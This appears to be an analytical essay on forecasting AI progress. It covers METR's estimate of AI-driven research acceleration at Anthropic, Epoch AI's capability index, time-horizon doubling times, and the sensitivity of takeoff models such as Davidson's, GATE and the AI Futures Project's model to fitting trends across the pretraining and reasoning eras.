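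METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, so an unusually large training run is a poor explanation for it. Steady growth in compute still contributed to Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Since progress was measured at 1.9 times its earlier pace, that share would mean AI assistance alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

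The speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also includes unreleased models. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its higher figure to the newer models.

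Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check. The table below follows the best score at each date, using the releases of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as the first two dates and the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as the last:

| Period | Best Anthropic model, points a year | Best model from any company, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | 15 |
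| September 2025 to July 2026 | 19 | 15 |

Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of about 1.5 on an index it doesn't control, while the pace of the industry-wide record hardly changed. Anthropic's best public model was three points behind the record in September 2025 and held the record by June 2026. Some of the company's acceleration therefore came from catching up with OpenAI, which is easier than advancing the record. The comparison leaves out the unreleased models. Ending it in June, when Claude Fable 5 came out, would raise Anthropic's factor to 1.7 and the industry's to 1.2.

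Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. Its August risk report described AI as speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but considered a higher true effect plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. By that calculation, the two organisations disagreed more about how to describe the number than about the number itself.

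Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

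Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Faster individual work also speeds up the whole company by much less, since experiments still need compute and time.

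Forecasters disagree about how much faster research labour would speed up overall AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to run about 5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around 8, and by Anthropic's statements at about 40. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, a true 12-fold speed-up in labour would make progress 2.9, 2.3 or 1.6 times as fast, respectively. Even a reliable survey would therefore leave the effect on progress uncertain by almost a factor of two.

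The amount of code written doesn't settle the question either. In a July note, METR (2026) considered two explanations for an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers then moving their time to other bottlenecks, or only modestly faster, with researchers finding many more uses for the extra code.

### One line, several futures

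The index could keep rising at the same pace if AI sped up research enough to offset the end of the RL catch-up. If the end of the catch-up would have cut the pace from 14 points a year to 7.6, research would have to go 1.84 times as fast to restore it. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, though nobody has measured such a large speed-up across the industry. From the index alone, a forecaster couldn't tell this case from one in which the catch-up was still under way and AI hadn't affected research at all.

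The two cases lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from 14 points a year and shows what the next three years might bring under four simplified assumptions:

| What happens next | Points in each year | Three-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| RL finishes catching up after one year | 14, 7.6, 7.6 | 29 |
| Extra inference stops adding to the record now | 12, 12, 12 | 36 |
| Better methods keep arriving at the same rate | 14, 14, 14 | 42 |
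| AI speeds up research by another 25% each year | 14, 17.5, 21.9 | 53 |

The 25% figure is only an illustration. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

Different data would distinguish these cases. A record of RL compute over time would show whether the catch-up has ended, and scores at a fixed token budget would isolate the effect of longer answers. The most useful evidence that AI-assisted research is responsible would be a speed-up at several companies whose training compute had not started growing faster. So far METR has published such evidence for one company, and Epoch AI's index doesn't yet show a similar acceleration overall.

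## What goes wrong when a takeoff model is fitted across both eras?

A takeoff model estimates how quickly AI will go from doing some human work to doing nearly all of it. It needs a rule that converts inputs such as compute into the share of tasks AI can automate. Because most of that range is still beyond current AI, modellers extend past trends. If they fit a single trend to both the pretraining and reasoning eras, their forecasts can be off by a year for a nearby milestone and by several years for a distant one.

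### Where the older relationships enter

In Davidson's best guess, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^32 FLOP and all of them after a run of 10^36, assuming 2020 algorithms. He called the distance between them the "effective FLOP gap" and ranked it second among the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed, behind the compute needed for full automation. Some of his evidence came from pretrained models. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain size with IQ suggested a gap of only about two orders of magnitude, and he settled on four.

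He also assumed slow algorithmic progress. In the simple version of his calculation, where AI crosses the gap in eight years, better software doubles effective compute every 2.2 years. With the eight-month doubling time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for pretraining, AI would cross the gap in about five years. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, which includes post-training, it would take about three years.

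The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally predicted full automation in 2040, and that newer data on compute and algorithms move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. That update changes how fast the inputs grow, but the size of the gap is still a guess from 2023.

*GATE* uses training compute and inference compute to calculate the share of economic tasks that AI can automate. Its vulnerable parameter is the effective compute at which AI can do all of these tasks, because it assumes that ability still follows compute as it did before reasoning models. Errors in this parameter compound because the core of the model is what Epoch AI describes as a feedback loop, in which investment buys compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as further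 work, so Epoch AI had not yet refitted the parameter to reasoning models.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from METR's time horizons instead. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster chooses the time horizon such an AI would need, the present doubling time, and how much easier or harder each further doubling gets. The model uses these choices to calculate the effective compute required.

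Both eras affect the model's estimate of the present doubling time, which the project has re-fitted. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, showed how much this estimate matters. If horizons grew as a plain exponential, his forecast for the Automated Coder was 2034 with his other settings unchanged. With the reasoning era's doubling time of roughly four months, it was 2030.

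### A working month on three lines

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings away. METR's three doubling times give different dates for reaching it:

| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Months needed | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 24.5 | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 16.3 | June 2027 |
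| 2024 | 88.6 days | 11.1 | January 2027 |

These dates only illustrate sensitivity to the doubling time. They combine a starting value from after METR's March 2026 correction with doubling times from before it. The starting value is also uncertain, but it matters less than the doubling time. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes, METR's estimate without its public tasks, would delay the dates by two to five months, while the first and last rows are 13 months apart.

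### Averaging two slopes

The lines from 2019 and 2023 each average a slow pace with a fast one, so each gives the right date only if future progress has the same mix of the two.

The error grows with the distance to the milestone. Milestones in takeoff models usually involve tasks much longer than a month, often at a higher success rate. Suppose full coding automation requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Opus 4.6 could do 70 minutes at that success rate, which leaves 10.7 doublings. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, the 2024 line reaches 2,000 hours in September 2028 and the 2019 line in November 2031. The choice of starting year moves this date by more than three years, compared with 13 months for the nearer milestone.

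### Reading a one-time gain as faster growth

Davidson's simple calculation shows how much this mistake can matter. At half an order of magnitude a year, AI takes eight years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude. Suppose reasoning training is worth a single tenfold increase in effective compute. If developers adopt it while AI is crossing the gap, they have three orders of magnitude left to cover in other ways, and the crossing takes six years. If they adopt it before AI can do 20% of tasks, the crossing starts two years sooner but still takes eight years.

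A forecaster who mistook this one-off gain for a tenfold gain every year would add an order of magnitude per year to the growth rate and predict that the crossing would take 2.7 years.

The ECI contains a real jump of this kind, though a smaller one. In June 2026, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was roughly 18 points above the extended non-reasoning line, and the jump accounts for 4.7 of those points. Treating the whole gap as growth since September 2024 makes reasoning models seem to gain about 10 points a year on the older trend, when the difference in slope is nearer 7.6 points a year. Over three years, that would overstate the score by about eight points.

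### Counting one gain twice

Many takeoff models calculate the growth of time horizons in two steps:

doublings per year = doublings per tenfold effective compute × factors of ten per year

METR's longest fit gives 1.86 doublings a year, and the one from 2024 gives 4.12, which is 2.2 times as many. A modeller can explain the faster pace in two ways, both of which match the data. One is to treat reasoning as an algorithmic improvement, so that effective compute grows 2.2 times as fast on a log scale. The other is to assume that effective compute grows as before and each tenfold increase produces 2.2 times as many doublings.

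If a modeler takes the higher algorithmic growth rate from one study and the steeper horizon trend from another, the model uses both explanations at once. The modeled horizon then doubles 9.1 times a year, or every 40 days. At that pace, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 would have reached a working month in July 2026, half a year earlier than on METR's fastest trend line.

The AI Futures Project found an error of this type in its own model, which counted AI's help with AI research twice. Observed progress already included some of that help, but the program calibrated this progress against the slower growth in effective compute that people alone would have produced. This made each increase in effective compute look too productive, and the simulation then added AI's help again. The AI Futures Project corrected the error in August 2026, noting that the old shortcut would make the forecast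 arrival of an Automated Coder too early.

### Leaving inference out of a threshold

A threshold of 10^36 FLOP of training compute is clear only if it also specifies how long the model may think, because a model trained with less compute might do the same tasks given enough thinking time. A forecaster who ignores this will predict too late a date for the first demonstration. The predicted date at which companies can afford to use the AI widely could still be right, or even too early.

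Davidson did include a tradeoff between training and inference. He thought letting an AI think for longer might cut the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including this made his best-guess date about five years earlier. In one example, a developer trains a model with 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold, and has enough chips to run 100 billion copies of an AI that meets the threshold. On those chips, the smaller model might do only as much work as one billion such copies, a hundredth as much.

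A takeoff model is seriously wrong if it lowers the training threshold to account for longer thinking but still counts all 100 billion copies as workers. Chips that let one copy think for longer can't run another copy at the same time.

Davidson's evidence for the exchange also came from before reasoning models. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. That rate may not apply to later models, since RL changes what a model can do with extra tokens, and it also depends on the task. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at a horizon of around ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 passed two hours. Extra tokens can therefore substitute for training on ten-minute tasks, but no practical number of them would let GPT-4o match GPT-5 on two-hour tasks.

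The definition of the Automated Coder avoids part of this problem because it includes cost. A company wouldn't give up its engineers for an AI that was more expensive to run. But the forecast's model still has only one measure of training, and in August the project called the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

### Why the AI Futures Project changed its dates

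The AI Futures Project's first large revision came mostly from changes to its modelling, not from new results. Its April 2025 model, with median settings, put a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder, in January 2027. Its December 2025 model put it in December 2031. According to the project, about two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before that milestone, one from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and one from counting the compute that experiments need. The remaining year came from changed parameter estimates, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

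Three months later the dates moved back towards the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median of his colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave these reasons:

- They switched to METR's newer task suite, on which the trend is faster.
- Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend of the period since 2024.
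- After further analysis of the data, they cut the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Only some of this is new information about AI. METR's change of task suite had already made the growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 look faster, even though the models and dates were the same. Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for reaching the forecast milestone.

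A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much the requirement mattered. Starting from the 70-minute 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, these are the months needed:

| Doubling time | Three-year requirement | One-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 68 | 59 |
| 4 months | 49 | 43 |

Changing both settings shortens the forecast by 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of those months, depending on which change is made first. This is not an exact breakdown of Kokotajlo's revision, because the full model also lets AI speed up research and later doublings come faster. The faster trend was probably the larger cause, since Lifland's median moved by a similar amount and the update lists no change to his requirement.

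Kokotajlo used Opus 4.6 twice in his forecast, as a point on the horizon trend and as his reason for lowering the requirement. This is legitimate if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, but he counted the same evidence twice if the horizon already reflected the abilities that impressed him.

The requirement could reasonably have risen instead. In December, Kokotajlo had written that a faster exponential would change how he interpreted horizon lengths. If each doubling now represents a smaller gain in ability, an Automated Coder may need a longer horizon than he assumed under the slower trend.

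### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August 2026 the project wanted an alternative to time horizons, because nobody could say which horizon would amount to full coding automation. It added a forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

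time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1))

U_now is today's uplift, and U_AC is the uplift at which the AI could replace the engineers, called the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as 2 for U_now and 20 for U_AC, with a doubling time of five months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The result is very sensitive to the value assumed for today's uplift. An uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, would delay the date to spring 2030. An uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic employees, would bring it forward to September 2027.

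The doubling time depends on surveys that aren't closely comparable. Anthropic's employees reported a median uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a geometric mean of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The earlier survey covered people selected as the heaviest users of the company's coding tool. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The project lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

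To forecast revenue, the project fitted the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the ECI and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 index points. It acknowledged that this fit leaves out other causes of revenue growth, including the share of compute that companies use to serve customers.

The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three use the same model and the same projections of compute and labour, which the project hadn't updated since December. All three methods also depend on the recent pace of progress. If the ECI's rise slowed from 15 points a year to 7.6, as it might once the RL catch-up ends, the revenue formula would give growth of 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. Growth in horizons and uplift would probably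 slow too, so all three methods could be wrong together.

The model still treats the ECI as a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute. The project set the line to pass through the current score of 161 and rise at the current rate of 15 points a year. This avoids averaging the two eras, but it also assumes that the reasoning-era rate will continue indefinitely unless growth in effective compute changes.

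The overall forecasts in August were only slightly earlier than in April. The August forecasts were also defined more precisely, as the dates when the milestones would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Some forecasters had already assumed this pace and others hadn't thought much about it, so small differences between the two sets of dates have no clear meaning. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by late November, so its forecasts predate METR's November evaluations.

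### The long series or the recent one

The long series has more data, which matters when a few models can change the slope. It also includes slow periods, such as the year after GPT-4, and more of them will probably occur over a forecast of several years. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. If the fast pace began in spring 2024, then in late 2026 the rule would predict that it will last until about mid-2029.

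Supporters of long series also hope that earlier breaks average out. That requires a series with several breaks, and METR's has only one clear candidate. The weight a fit gives each pace of progress therefore depends on where the series starts and doesn't reflect how often AI progress changes speed. The record of training compute since 1952 is better suited to averaging, but it doesn't measure what the models could do.

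The recent series reflects the process developers use now, including RL and long chains of thought. The project noted in April that this series also predicted the first models of 2026 better. Its weakness is that the process was changing. In December, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, as the RL catch-up ended.

The recent series is better for forecasts of up to a year, because a slowdown would have little time to cause a large error. Neither series is good enough alone for takeoff forecasts that need ten more doublings.

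### Keeping the eras apart

A forecaster can fit the two eras separately and give each pace a probability, but those probabilities should apply to the resulting dates, not to the doubling times. If doubling times of 88.6 and 196.5 days are equally likely, averaging them gives 143 days and puts the one-month horizon at the end of July 2027, although neither pace leads to that date. A mixture of the two forecasts gives equal probability to dates around January 2027 and dates around February 2028.

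Even the slower of these lines partly reflects the newer pace, because METR's fit from 2019 includes the recent models. A clean comparison would fit the older pace only to models from before the break. The older data can't show how likely progress is to return to that pace, so the forecaster would have to judge that separately.

Kokotajlo also raised the possibility of giving each year some chance that a new paradigm changes the slope. At 15% a year, for example, the chance of at least one change within three years is 39%. This would widen the model's range for distant dates, even if the current trend fitted perfectly. The history of breaks is too short to judge whether 15% is a good estimate.

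### Giving RL and inference their own inputs

Separate fits still treat time as the cause of progress. A takeoff model also has to predict what happens when a particular input stops growing, so it needs a formula such as

capability = a + k·log P + r·log R + g·log I + m·(log R × log I)

P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute, and I is inference compute per task. The constants k, r and g measure the return to each, and m allows RL to increase the return to longer thinking. The model would give each input its own growth rate and limit, and subtract the chips used for longer thinking from those available to run more copies. This would prevent the omitted-variable bias that occurs when a fit attributes the effect of longer answers to training compute.

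The formula has five constants, and outsiders know R for very few leading models. The inputs also rose together after 2024, so many combinations of constants would fit equally well. Forecasters can measure g by running one model at several token budgets, but for r they would have to borrow estimates from smaller experiments and try a wide range of values. *GATE* already has part of the formula's structure, with separate inputs for training and inference.

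### Testing forecasts on later data

A good fit to both eras doesn't show that a model could have predicted one from the other. Epoch AI tested its eight curves on later scores and checked whether the winner depended on a few points by leaving out each model in turn, or successive tenths of the daily data. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed among the best. Takeoff modellers could use the same procedure for the parts of their models that predict compute, benchmark scores or horizons.

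The seven-month doubling time does badly on such a test. Starting from GPT-4o's five minutes in May 2024, it gives 36 minutes for November 2025. METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about nine times as long. The test even favors the older trend, because the 196.5-day figure is already based partly on models from the fast period.

The AI Futures Project publicly checks its forecasts by comparing events with *AI 2027*. In April it judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from the grading, because the project removed older predictions from the August comparison. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, about a year before Kokotajlo's April median.

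These tests can reveal a bad trend within months, but they can't check the final step from capability to full automation, which nobody has observed. Davidson partly checked it by discarding any settings that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This alone lowered his median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. His limits described AI in 2023, so repeating the check with current measurements of what work AI can do and what it costs to run would be a direct way to re-fit the gap to reasoning models.
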